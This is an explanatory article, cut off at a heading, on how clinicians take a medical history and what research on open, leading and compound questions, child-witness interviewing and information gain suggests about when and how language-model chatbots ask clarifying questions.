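# Clinical history taking as a model for how conversational agents should ask questions

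## History taking and question-asking by language models: the basics

History taking is the part of a medical visit when the clinician asks questions and listens to learn what is wrong with the patient and what may be relevant to it. Medical schools teach and test it as a skill. Conversational agents built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) face a similar task when someone types a short, incomplete request, because they can either answer immediately or ask for more information. Much of what clinicians teach about asking questions concerns conversation rather than disease, so it is a plausible standard for agents too.

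### What a medical history contains

The history starts with the presenting complaint, the problem the patient gives as the reason for the visit. The clinician asks when it began, where it is, how bad it is, and what brings it on or eases it. Past illnesses and operations come next, then medicines and allergies, illnesses that run in the family, and personal and social circumstances, such as work, housing and drinking. Ashford's *Calgary-Cambridge Process Skills*, a set of slides for teaching doctors in the UK's National Health Service, adds a "systems review", in which the doctor asks about symptoms in the rest of the body that nobody has mentioned. The clinician also summarises the story back to the patient, who can correct or add to it.

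Ashford points out that the traditional headings all tell a student what to find out, but not how. A student who reads them aloud from top to bottom will fill in the form but may still miss why the patient came. The list also omits what the patient believes is wrong, what worries them about it, and what help they expected. The physician Frederic Platt went further in American Medical News' *Conversation, rapport key to evolving world of medical history taking* (2009), arguing that a history "does not exist to be taken" because the patient and clinician make it together. The patient tells it, and the clinician checks and interprets it. Platt prefers the term "medical interview".

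Much of diagnosis depends on this conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one. The sample was small and doctors in 1975 had fewer tests available, but *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) draws on that study and two later ones to estimate that history taking provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses.

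### Open, closed, leading and compound questions

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic with headaches. The doctor says, "Tell me about the headaches." This request works as an open question because she can choose what to say and how much. She says they come on in the afternoon, mostly at work, and started around the time she changed her blood pressure tablets. The doctor asks, "Do they ever wake you at night?" This is a closed question, and she says no. Then the doctor makes a mistake and asks a leading question, "It's probably stress, isn't it?" She can tell from the wording which answer the doctor expects, and she may agree out of politeness. The doctor also asks a compound question, "Any vomiting, blurred vision or weakness in your arms?" If she says no, the doctor cannot tell whether she has ruled out all three symptoms or only the last one she heard.

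She mentioned the tablets because she had the chance to. A doctor working through closed questions would have had to think of them first. Platt compares the closed-question habit to a waiter who asks about each dish in turn (steak? fish and chips? a sundae?) instead of handing over the menu. Closed questions are useful after the patient has told the story, for filling gaps and ruling out dangers.

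### Four norms and where clinicians learn them

Four norms of clinical questioning carry over most directly to agents: starting with open questions, avoiding leading ones, asking permission before raising sensitive subjects, and asking only with a purpose. Clinicians often learn these from the Calgary-Cambridge guide, a consultation framework that Kurtz and Silverman published in 1996. GPnotebook's *Calgary-Cambridge observation guide* lists the framework's five tasks, from initiating the session to closing it. Ashford counts 71 skills under these tasks and reassures trainees that no consultation uses them all. Ireland's health service, the HSE, teaches the same guide with a filmed consultation in which the clinician opens with "How can we help you today?" and later asks, "Anything else?"

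*Calgary Cambridge* (Kurtz, Silverman and Draper, 1998) supports some of the norms more clearly than others. It is clearest on starting open, recommending an opening question, then attentive listening, then a gradual move from open to closed questions. It has no separate item against leading questions, but it says the clinician should hear the opening statement without "interrupting or directing" the patient's response, and a leading question clearly directs. Its one explicit line on asking permission concerns the physical examination, though it also tells clinicians to handle embarrassing and disturbing topics sensitively. In Ashford's version, the doctor also obtains consent to the interview itself where necessary.

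The norm about purpose requires the most interpretation. The guide has clinicians explain their reason for asking any question that might seem unconnected to the conversation, and a clinician who cannot think of a reason has a good reason to drop the question. The RCGP, the professional body that examines the UK's general practitioners, addresses the same fault in its training toolkit, which classes inappropriate questions about a patient's social situation as a form of false empathy.

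Many trainee doctors fear that open questions will produce long, rambling answers, according to a guide from the Yorkshire and the Humber Deanery, which trains doctors in northern England. The deanery doubts that this happens and suggests that trainees test it for themselves.

### How a language model comes to ask, or not

*Calgary Cambridge* also warns clinicians against giving advice or reassurance too early. Language models have behaved very differently from trained doctors in this respect. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 888 replies from four late-2024 chatbots to questions such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" The chatbots almost always answered immediately. Missing history taking was the most common fault the physicians found, even though they marked it only where it had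 made the reply worse.

Training is part of the explanation. A language model first learns to predict the next words of a text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, and after that usually apply preference training, in which annotators compare possible replies to the same message and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this comparison discourages clarifying questions because annotators see only the next reply. A full answer based on a guess at the user's meaning looks complete, while a clarifying question looks incomplete because its benefit would appear only a turn later. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the behaviour.

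*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in chat logs, users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, and users made about sixteen times as many follow-up requests as the models. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. However, users and assistants have different jobs, which complicates the comparison. In a dataset where people played the assistant, those people also clarified in about 2% of turns. The tasks differed, so the models may still clarify too little, but the gap in follow-ups is the firmer finding because it was less than twofold between human users and human assistants.

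*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that increasingly ask before answering, although *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still calls such behaviour scarce. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says the assistant should ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" when it may have misunderstood a task. OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules and evaluates whether they do. But the phrase "as appropriate" leaves open when the assistant should ask, which is the hard part.

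The easiest way to change how a model asks questions is to instruct it. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases that opened with a vague, harmless-sounding message, such as a sore leg that the patient blamed on a pulled muscle. Without instructions, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to first ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, none did. In a case of vomiting, the deciding fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. When a second model played this patient and gave medical facts only in answer to questions, the diabetes came up before a scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that an instruction can make a model ask questions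 before giving advice without getting it to ask the right ones.

A deeper change is to train the model differently. Zhang and colleagues changed the preference data. They simulated the user's answer to each clarifying question, let the model reply again, and only then judged which opening response had served the user better. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions. ALFA, a method for training models to ask better clinical questions, also uses preference pairs. Reinforcement learning doesn't need pairs. The model tries out replies or whole conversations, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train clarification, with a rubric to guide the reward.

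### Testing an interviewer

Medical schools hired actors to play patients because they could not rely on finding suitable real patients on examination day. A simulated patient, whether an actor or a language model, answers questions from a written case. The exercise tests questioning because the patient holds facts back until someone asks. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the model playing the patient has a list of questions and answers. It looks for one that matches what the agent asked and replies "Not sure" if nothing does.

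The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) consists of such encounters. Every trainee interviews simulated patients presenting the same cases, and examiners score each interview on set criteria. Researchers have also used the format to test agents, most prominently AMIE, a diagnostic system that did well in an OSCE-like evaluation, as Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*.

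Examiners need a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of each score level. Hua and colleagues used a simple scheme of this kind with four headings: whether the model drew out the important facts, corrected unsafe plans, sent the patient to the right level of care, and left a summary a clinician could use. They kept the headings separate because a model can send a patient to the right level of care without having found out why the patient needs it.

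Most research groups don't have time to grade thousands of transcripts by hand, so many use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Its grades need to be checked against human ones. Shaikh and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to label turns in their chat logs. It scored 0.75 against labels that three of them had agreed on, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing large sets of conversations but rather weak for judging a single one.

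### What lay users leave out

Doctors are trained to ask questions because patients do not know which facts matter. Chatbot users do not know either, and the best evidence of the consequences comes from a randomised study at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Three doctors had drafted the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home,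 mostly internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

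Accuracy fell at two points in the conversations. With a person involved, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model offered its suggestions. At least another 34 were lost between those suggestions and the participant's final answer. In 16 of 30 transcripts examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had the whole case in writing to copy from, which someone with real calf pain would not have.

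Better questions could recover some of the first loss. They would help less with the second, which arose when people chose among the conditions the models suggested. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of those were right. The data date from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Another result matters for testing those newer models. A language model playing the participant named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

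The Oxford study did not vary how much the chatbots asked, so it cannot show that asking more would have helped. Breda and colleagues did vary this, randomising 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a Google agent between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate. The agent was counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one participants reported receiving from their own clinician. Self-reported diagnoses are noisy, but the noise should affect all five versions equally. The two interviewing versions that followed the standard questions of a medical history scored 77.5%, and the two that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could easily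 be due to chance.

Asking questions also has a drawback that diagnostic accuracy does not measure. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an assistant that either answered directly or asked two clarifying questions first. Those who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of the task's requirements.

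## Opening with a broad question and letting the person answer

Each step of the Calgary-Cambridge opening, from the broad invitation to the first closed question, prevents a particular mistake. Language models make several of the same mistakes, although some are impossible in a typed conversation and others are easier to make.

### The opening, step by step

A broad opening question lets the patient choose the subject. Many doctors instead ask the patient to confirm something from the notes, such as "I understand you're having some sinus problems today?" If the patient says yes, the visit becomes about sinuses. *The Structure of Patients' Presenting Concerns* (2009) analysed videotapes of 302 visits to 77 physicians. General inquiries such as "What can I do for you today?" made up 62% of the opening questions, and requests for confirmation made up 27%. Patients who heard a general inquiry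 talked for longer and mentioned more separate symptoms. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the questions weren't randomly assigned and a doctor may ask for confirmation because the patient has already told a nurse the story. Robinson and Heritage (2006) found that patients with acute problems rated doctors' listening higher when the doctors opened with a general inquiry, and concluded that patients want the chance to explain things in their own terms, however much they use it.

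After the invitation, the doctor says very little. A nod, an "uh-huh" or a "go on" (textbooks call this facilitation) keeps the patient talking without steering them. Seizing on the first thing the patient mentions is a mistake. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient’s Agenda*, analysed recordings of 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors in the US and Canada. When doctors cut an opening statement short, they did so after the first concern 76% of the time, and patients then got through the rest of their concerns in only 8% of visits. Marvel and colleagues call this "redirection" rather than interruption, because a doctor can do it without talking over anyone. Even an open question such as "Tell me more about your pain" counts, because it commits the conversation to pain before the doctor knows the patient's other concerns.

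The doctor therefore asks for the full list, usually by repeating "Anything else?" until the patient has nothing to add (the choice between "anything" and "something" matters). Without the list, the doctor may spend most of the visit on the patient's second most important problem and hear about the most important one only as the patient is leaving. In the visits Marvel and colleagues analysed, patients raised a new concern late 34.9% of the time when the doctor had never asked for their concerns, and 14.9% of the time when the doctor had. Letting patients finish the list made less difference: they raised late concerns 15.8% of the time when they had finished and 22.7% when they had not, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for asking about concerns than for letting patients finish their answer.

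The list also doesn't have to be complete before anything else happens. Some patients keep back an emotional subject until they trust the doctor, and others remember things later. In 34 of the visits, the doctor alternated between a focused invitation ("Tell me more about the leg pain") and a general one ("Anything else?"). Doctors with extra training in communication conducted most of these visits. Marvel and colleagues admit it is a weakness that the coding scheme classed these focused invitations as redirections.

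Closed questions come last. The Yorkshire and Humber Deanery marks trainees down for asking open questions at random stages, because the information then arrives in no useful order. But a doctor who never asks closed questions will miss things. Medical students in *Educational Impact of Generalist–Specialist Collaborative Outpatient Training for Medical Students* learned that open questions do not bring out symptoms that patients haven't noticed or consider unrelated. For example, someone with headaches may never mention that chewing hurts unless the doctor asks.

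In practice, doctors mostly ask closed questions. *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* counted 1,548 closed questions about current symptoms and 436 open ones in 212 consultations. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a doctor can ask several closed questions in the time a patient takes to answer one open question. When the doctor starts asking closed questions matters more than how many they ask.

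### Eleven seconds, or six

Doctors often interrupt patients very early. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues (2018) studied recordings of 112 visits in and around the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Doctors asked patients what concerns had brought them in during 40 of the visits (36%). They did so in 49% of primary care visits and 20% of specialist visits. In 27 of the 40 visits (67%), the doctor interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds, usually with a closed question. The 13 patients who finished answering took a median of 6 seconds.

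Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, called this interpretation self-contradictory. If patients need only 6 seconds and doctors wait 11, at least half the patients should have said what they came to say before the doctor cut in.

The trouble with this objection is that the two medians come from different patients. Someone who only wants to say "No, nothing new" finishes before any doctor could interrupt, so patients with long stories are more likely to be interrupted. Nobody knows how long the 27 interrupted patients would have gone on. Singh Ospina and colleagues suspect that many of the short statements came from patients with no concerns, and they cite earlier studies in which patients who could talk freely took 92 seconds on average.

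Mohammed and Yeung are right to distrust the 6 seconds, though, because the figure could also be misread as proof that letting patients finish takes almost no extra time. A figure from Marvel and colleagues has the same weakness. Their patients who completed a list of concerns took 32 seconds on average, only 6 more than patients whom the doctor redirected, but those who finished may have had less to say. Total visit length is more reassuring, at about 15 minutes whether or not the patient had finished.

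The 36% figure does not depend on the timings, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But it may still exaggerate the problem, because the recordings came from trials of decision aids for conditions such as osteoporosis and Graves' disease (an overactive thyroid), and in many of those visits both people presumably knew why they were there. Earlier studies that Singh Ospina and colleagues cite found that doctors asked in 40 to 75% of visits. Part of that range may come from differences in measurement, since researchers have defined agenda-setting inconsistently, according to *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, the protocol for a review of the subject.

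It is also unclear how much harm interruptions do. Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues (2022), in *Physicians’ and Patients’ Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, coded 2,405 interruptions in 84 Dutch consultations and classed 82.9% as cooperative, meaning they kept to the subject and helped the conversation along. Patients made more than half of them. When the doctor interrupted first, it was after 36 seconds on average, and 89% of these first interruptions were cooperative.

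These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Plug and colleagues counted only speech that began before the other person had finished a turn. One of their cooperative examples is a doctor asking "how long does it take?" while a patient describes a problem with balance. Singh Ospina and colleagues would have classed the same question as an interruption if the patient never got back to the rest of their concerns. Even a friendly, relevant question from an attentive doctor can keep a patient from raising a second concern.

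### Do open questions produce more information?

The best direct evidence from medicine comes from a Japanese study, *Open-Ended Questions* (Takemura, Sakurai and colleagues, 2005), which analysed 1,220 five-minute interviews between medical students and simulated patients. Students who made better use of open questions obtained more information. The standardised cases are a strength because every student had the same facts to find. However, the faculty physicians' scores for questioning and the measure of information both came from the interview evaluation sheet, so a generally impressive student may have scored well on both.

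Takemura, Atsumi and Tsuda studied 315 real outpatients in *Identifying Medical Interview Behaviors that Best Elicit Information from Patients* (2007). Three behaviours were associated with getting more information: facilitation, summarising the story back to the patient, and the "open-to-closed cone", which means gradually narrowing from broad questions to specific ones. The cone had the strongest association. The researchers also scored open questions, but these were not among the three. Every cone includes an open question, so the effect of open questions may have been counted as part of the cone's. It is also plausible that an open question achieves little if the doctor doesn't wait for the answer and follow it up.

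Both studies are correlational, and a talkative patient makes any interviewer seem effective. They also measure how much people say rather than whether it is true. Research on child witnesses can test accuracy, because an experimenter can show children an event and compare their answers with what happened.

### The ranking used for child witnesses

Police officers and psychologists who interview children about suspected abuse have a much stricter standard for questions than doctors do, because a bad question can put a false detail into the only evidence there is. One of the most thoroughly tested methods is the protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer starts with ground rules and rapport, lets the child practise describing something harmless, and then moves to the event itself. *Comparing the performance of a large language model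 and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol's ranking of question types, from most to least desirable.

| Type | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | As much as possible |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a game. Tell me more about that." | Often, to explore something the child has said |
| Directive question | "Where were you?" | When invitations have not produced a needed detail |
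| Option-posing question | "Was it day or night?" | Only when nothing else will work |
| Suggestive question | "He hit you, didn't he?" | Never |

The ranking reflects how each type of question uses memory. An invitation makes the child search their memory and describe what happened. A yes/no question only requires the child to recognise something that sounds right, so children guess more and say "I don't know" less often. Adults are less suggestible than six-year-olds, which weakens the case for applying the whole ranking to patients or chatbot users. The ranking is still a more detailed version of the open-to-closed cone, and it usefully adds the cued invitation, which follows up a particular point without suggesting anything new about it.

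### ChatGPT questions 40 children

Sun and colleagues tested whether a language model could follow these principles. In 2023 they showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a short film of a man and a child playing a game and taking photographs. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, interviewed 40 of the children, with an assistant typing in each answer and reading out the next question. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. The model and the students had nearly identical instructions, including to always try to use open questions.

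Neither did so. The researchers classed open and directive questions as "recommended" and everything else as not. On average, ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child, of which 3.2 were recommended, and the students asked about 23, of which 5.6 were recommended. The proportions were almost the same, at 29% and 27%. Separating the types gives a worse picture of the model:

| Question type | ChatGPT (435 questions) | Students (872 questions) |
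|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Too long or several at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated or unrelated | 1.6% | 15.3% |

The 0.2% is a single question. Sun and colleagues' own counts don't support their conclusion that ChatGPT was competent at forming questions that follow best practice. It was, however, better than the students at staying on the subject and avoiding repetition.

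The children's answers were about equally useful in both groups. ChatGPT obtained 8.5 distinct correct details per child and the students 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are only about a tenth of what was in the film. ChatGPT obtained roughly two false details per child and the students three, but it obtained no fewer per question. It obtained about twice as many new correct details per question (0.90 against 0.46), though a short interview has an advantage on this measure because the first few questions collect the easy details. The children also had more time with ChatGPT, because typing and reading aloud stretched the gap between an answer and the next question to 8.6 seconds, against 3.5 for the students. The researchers think the pauses may have helped the children remember.

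Across both groups, children gave an average of 1.58 correct details after a recommended question and 0.97 after any other question. They also gave slightly more incorrect details after recommended questions, which the researchers had not expected. In this experiment, recommended questions therefore got children to say more without making them noticeably more accurate, with one incorrect detail for every nine correct ones, compared with one for every eight after other questions. Nearly all the recommended questions were directive questions, so the result is very little evidence about true invitations.

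The set-up was also easy, with cooperative children, a short and harmless film, and an interview immediately afterward. ChatGPT interviewed the children whose slots no student had booked, so assignment was close to random. The students were beginners, so matching them is a low standard. The model's most serious fault may have been stopping too soon, often shortly after the child had given some information.

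### Good at the next question, bad at the conversation

A later study separates two skills that the experiment with children had combined. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave people and models 100 excerpts from real abuse interviews and asked them to write the next question. With the same instructions as the people, GPT-4 wrote invitations 10.2% of the time and option-posing questions 33.4%, compared with 5.4% and 31.4% for psychologists. The researchers then rewrote the prompt, cutting the explanations and adding direct examples of good and bad questions. GPT-4's invitations rose to 67.8% and its option-posing questions fell to 3.7%.

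The comparison with psychologists is unfair to them. The researchers recruited them online, and they had a background in psychology but were not trained child interviewers. They also never got the improved instructions. Comparing the two prompts is more informative. The model could already write an invitation, and a few examples were enough to get it to do so most of the time.

GPT-4 did badly in the other task, which the researchers ran before this one. It conducted 16 whole interviews in Japanese with animated child avatars, and only 33% of its questions were recommended ones, compared with 71% for psychologists and police officers who had received feedback on earlier practice interviews. It got 1.6 of the nine facts each avatar held, while the professionals got 5.4. It produced very few false details, however. These scores show that the model had trouble asking recommended questions in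 sequence, but not that such questions work, because the avatars' designers programmed them to release facts in response to those questions.

The transcripts show how this happened. The avatars were evasive, as children in these interviews often are, and the model took up whatever subject they raised. In an interview about a worrying incident, an avatar said it loved anime. The model asked what kind, and the conversation moved on to the penguins in *Madagascar*. When an avatar said "I don't know", the model tended to reassure it and change the subject or stop. It also kept asking several questions at once, despite an instruction to ask only one.

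The model's questions about anime were open, friendly and based on the child's own words, so many of them would look good by the usual checklist. But listening without interrupting only helps if the interviewer remembers what the conversation is for, and the model had no plan for getting back to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models keep track of long tasks far better, so these results no longer show how large the failures would be. It is still worth testing whether a new model can conduct a good interview, separately from whether it can write one good question.

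### What specialists criticised in model-written consultations

*Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* (Ismail, Ahmad Azman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Malaysian project that used GPT-5 to write both sides of doctor-patient consultations, in English and Malay, as training material for a simulated patient. Hospital consultants from nine specialties reviewed 59,184 question-and-answer pairs and rated the doctor's questions 4.52 out of 5 on average.

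The reviewers were more critical in their written comments. One complained of "Too many symptoms in one question", and another noted in Malay that this made it difficult for the patient to answer. Reviewers also objected to closed questions that came too early, and one wrote "Ask general first". Another suggested starting the review of other body systems by asking whether the patient had any other problems or symptoms, before going through the systems one at a time. Others found questions in the wrong order, such as one about associated symptoms that belonged much earlier, in the history of the main problem. Some questions were repeated, and some were unrelated to the patient's complaint.

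Ismail and colleagues did not count how often each fault occurred, so we cannot tell from the comments how often compound questions spoiled an exchange. The high average score doesn't settle this either, because reviewers gave a single score for everything from medical accuracy to natural language, and a compound question can be medically accurate. Some reviewers also seem to have used very little of the scale. The panel's only cardiologist was responsible for 2,843 exchanges, and the scores averaged 3.99 with almost no variation, so nearly every question must have received a 4.

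GPT-5 was not interviewing anyone in this study. Its prompt gave the diagnosis and the part of the history to cover, which may have led it to pack in symptoms that fit. Still, GPT-3.5 asked the children too many things at once, GPT-4 did the same with the avatars, and specialists found the same fault in the text from GPT-5, a much newer model.

### When the conversation is typed

Interruption has been a major concern for doctors since the 1980s. A conversational agent can't cut a person off after 11 seconds, because it receives a typed message only after the person has finished writing it. The person can also take as long as they like over the next answer.

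By the time the agent first replies, the user has already said what they want, so "What brings you here today?" would sound as though the agent had ignored it. Doctors have a similar problem when a patient has filled in a questionnaire in the waiting room. *Tailored opening questions to the context of using medical questionnaires* (Abe, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2023) argues that skill in these consultations doesn't depend on a particular wording, because the right words depend on what has gone before. The cued invitation from child interviewing suits an agent well. If someone writes that they have had headaches for a month and can't sleep, the agent can ask them to describe what the month has been like.

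Redirection, however, works just as well in writing. An agent that replies to the same message with six questions about the headaches, or with a page of advice about them, has chosen the first concern and dropped the second, as the doctors in the recordings did. The user will probably respond to what the agent wrote and may not mention the sleeplessness again.

Typing also makes it easy to ask too many questions at once. A doctor who asked ten in a row would see the patient's face and stop, but an agent can write ten as easily as one. If the user answers only three, the missing answers could mean "no", "I don't know" or "I stopped reading". Unlike a spoken list, a written one lets the user scroll back and answer point by point, so two or three short, numbered questions are probably harmless once the user has told the story. But as a first reply, they have the same drawback as a doctor's early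 closed questions.

How broad the first question should be depends on how much the user has written. When a message already describes the problem in detail, the agent mostly needs to fill gaps, so the focused questions that ALFA favours make sense. A broad question that invites the user to say more is a better response to a message like "I feel awful".

Agents that speak, like doctors, have to decide from a pause whether someone has finished or is only thinking. They may do better to wait the extra five seconds that ChatGPT's clumsy set-up gave the children than to reply at the speed of ordinary conversation.

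## Choosing the next question

Once a person has told their story, the interviewer has to pick one follow-up question from dozens of reasonable ones. Doctors mostly do this by thinking about what could be causing the problem and asking something that would help tell those causes apart.

### Hypotheses and checklists

Suppose a 50-year-old man has had a burning pain in his chest since lunch. His doctor considers acid reflux, a strained muscle and a heart attack. This list of possible causes is called the differential diagnosis, and the doctor revises it as the man answers questions. Asking whether the pain gets worse when he twists his body would help narrow the list, because people with a strained muscle usually say yes and people with the other two usually don't. Asking how much it hurts wouldn't help much, because all three can hurt a lot.

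Researchers described this way of working in the 1970s, after watching doctors and medical students think aloud while interviewing simulated patients. Doctors form one or a few hypotheses early and then look for information to confirm or refute them, according to a review called *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Students did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. Doing well on one case also didn't predict doing well on another. Choosing good questions therefore seems to depend more on knowledge of the problem at hand than on a general talent for questioning. If so, language models should be good at it, since they contain a great deal of medical knowledge.

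The alternative is to work through the headings of the medical history in order. Nierenberg (2017), in *The chief complaint driven medical history*, proposed a more focused method for students in emergency departments, where time is short. In *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, a later guide to the method, the student draws up a differential diagnosis from the presenting complaint and uses it to choose questions. A student using this method would ask the man with chest pain about heart disease in his family straight away, instead of waiting for the family history section.

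A doctor using this method risks asking only about what has come to mind. According to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a diagnosis that the doctor never considers is likely to go undetected even when evidence for it arrives. Doctors who think of several hypotheses early also ask more questions. A fixed list of questions protects against missing a diagnosis the doctor hasn't thought of, and doctors do use one. Those in *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* always began with standard exploratory questions that tested no particular hypothesis. For example, paediatricians asked about the child's birth, and kidney specialists asked about the urine. The doctors said the routine gave consistent results and saved mental effort, and one paediatrician used it to find the first clues to a diagnosis. So the two methods work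 well in sequence. A fixed list is also a reasonable fallback for an agent. In the trial by Breda and colleagues, versions that followed the standard history did no worse than versions that chose their own questions.

Doctors also ask about dangerous causes that are probably absent. In *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments*, many general practitioners said their priority was to rule out the "worst case", ahead of finding the diagnosis. For example, according to *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, only about 10% of suspected blood clots in the lung turn out to be real, but 18% of patients with a clot die within three months, and doctors had suspected it in fewer than half of the fatal cases. So it is worth asking someone with chest pain about a swollen leg or a recent operation, even though the answer will usually be no. In *Experiences of the Management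 of Uncertainty Amongst Musculoskeletal First Contact Practitioners*, clinicians who treat muscle and joint problems acknowledged that these "red flag" questions don't catch everything, and said they sometimes relied on gut instinct.

### Information gain

Statisticians have a way to put a number on how well a question separates the candidates. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces it to a 1956 proposal by Lindley. It starts from the doctor's current uncertainty, or entropy:

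H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of cause i, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The information gain of a question is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty the doctor can expect to have after the answer. For a yes/no question, *MedKGI* (2025), which describes a diagnostic agent, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

Gain = H − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

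Suppose the doctor gives reflux a probability of 0.5, the strained muscle 0.3 and the heart attack 0.2. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits.

A perfect question about reflux would get a yes from everyone with reflux and a no from everyone else. Half the time the man would say yes, which would leave no uncertainty. The other half of the time he would say no, which would leave a probability of 0.6 for the muscle and 0.4 for the heart attack, an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, so the doctor can expect to gain 1 bit from the question.

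A perfect question about the heart attack provides less information, because the answer is yes only 20% of the time. After a no, the probability of reflux is 0.625 and that of a muscle problem is 0.375, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty. A yes leaves none, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.76 bits and the gain is about 0.72 bits.

Real questions provide much less information. Suppose the doctor asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, and that 70% of people with a heart attack would say yes, along with 20% of people with either of the other problems. This question gains only 0.13 bits on average. A no still leaves a 9% chance of a heart attack. A yes, the most important answer the man could give, raises that chance from 20% to 47%, but it also slightly increases the doctor's uncertainty, to 1.51 bits, because it counts against the diagnosis that had been most likely.

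Picking the question with the highest gain at every step can also be short-sighted. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that a question with little immediate gain is sometimes necessary to reach a better one. Asking the man whether he takes any medicines may tell the doctor little by itself, but if he mentions taking painkillers for months, the doctor can ask about symptoms of an ulcer.

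### When the less informative question is better

Information gain treats all mistakes alike. Suppose we rate the harm of each mistake in arbitrary units: 100 for sending the man home with a heart attack, 10 for sending him to hospital unnecessarily, and 1 for confusing reflux with a strained muscle. The doctor always takes the action with the lowest expected harm.

Without another question, the doctor would send the patient to hospital, at an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The reflux question lowers this to 3, because after a no the doctor still has to send him in and will be wrong 60% of the time. The heart attack question lowers it to 0.3, because after a yes he correctly goes to hospital, and after a no the worst outcome is the wrong remedy for something minor.

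| | Information gain | Expected cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No further question | none | 8 |
| Perfect question about reflux | 1 bit | 3 |
| Perfect question about the heart attack | 0.72 bits | 0.3 |

The fall in expected harm is called the value of information, and it measures how much the answer should improve the decision. If every wrong diagnosis were equally harmful, the reflux question would be better by this measure too. The heart attack question is better only because the condition is so dangerous. Someone has to decide how harmful each error is, and people may reasonably disagree about how many needless trips to hospital are worth one heart attack caught in time.

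### Two methods for language models

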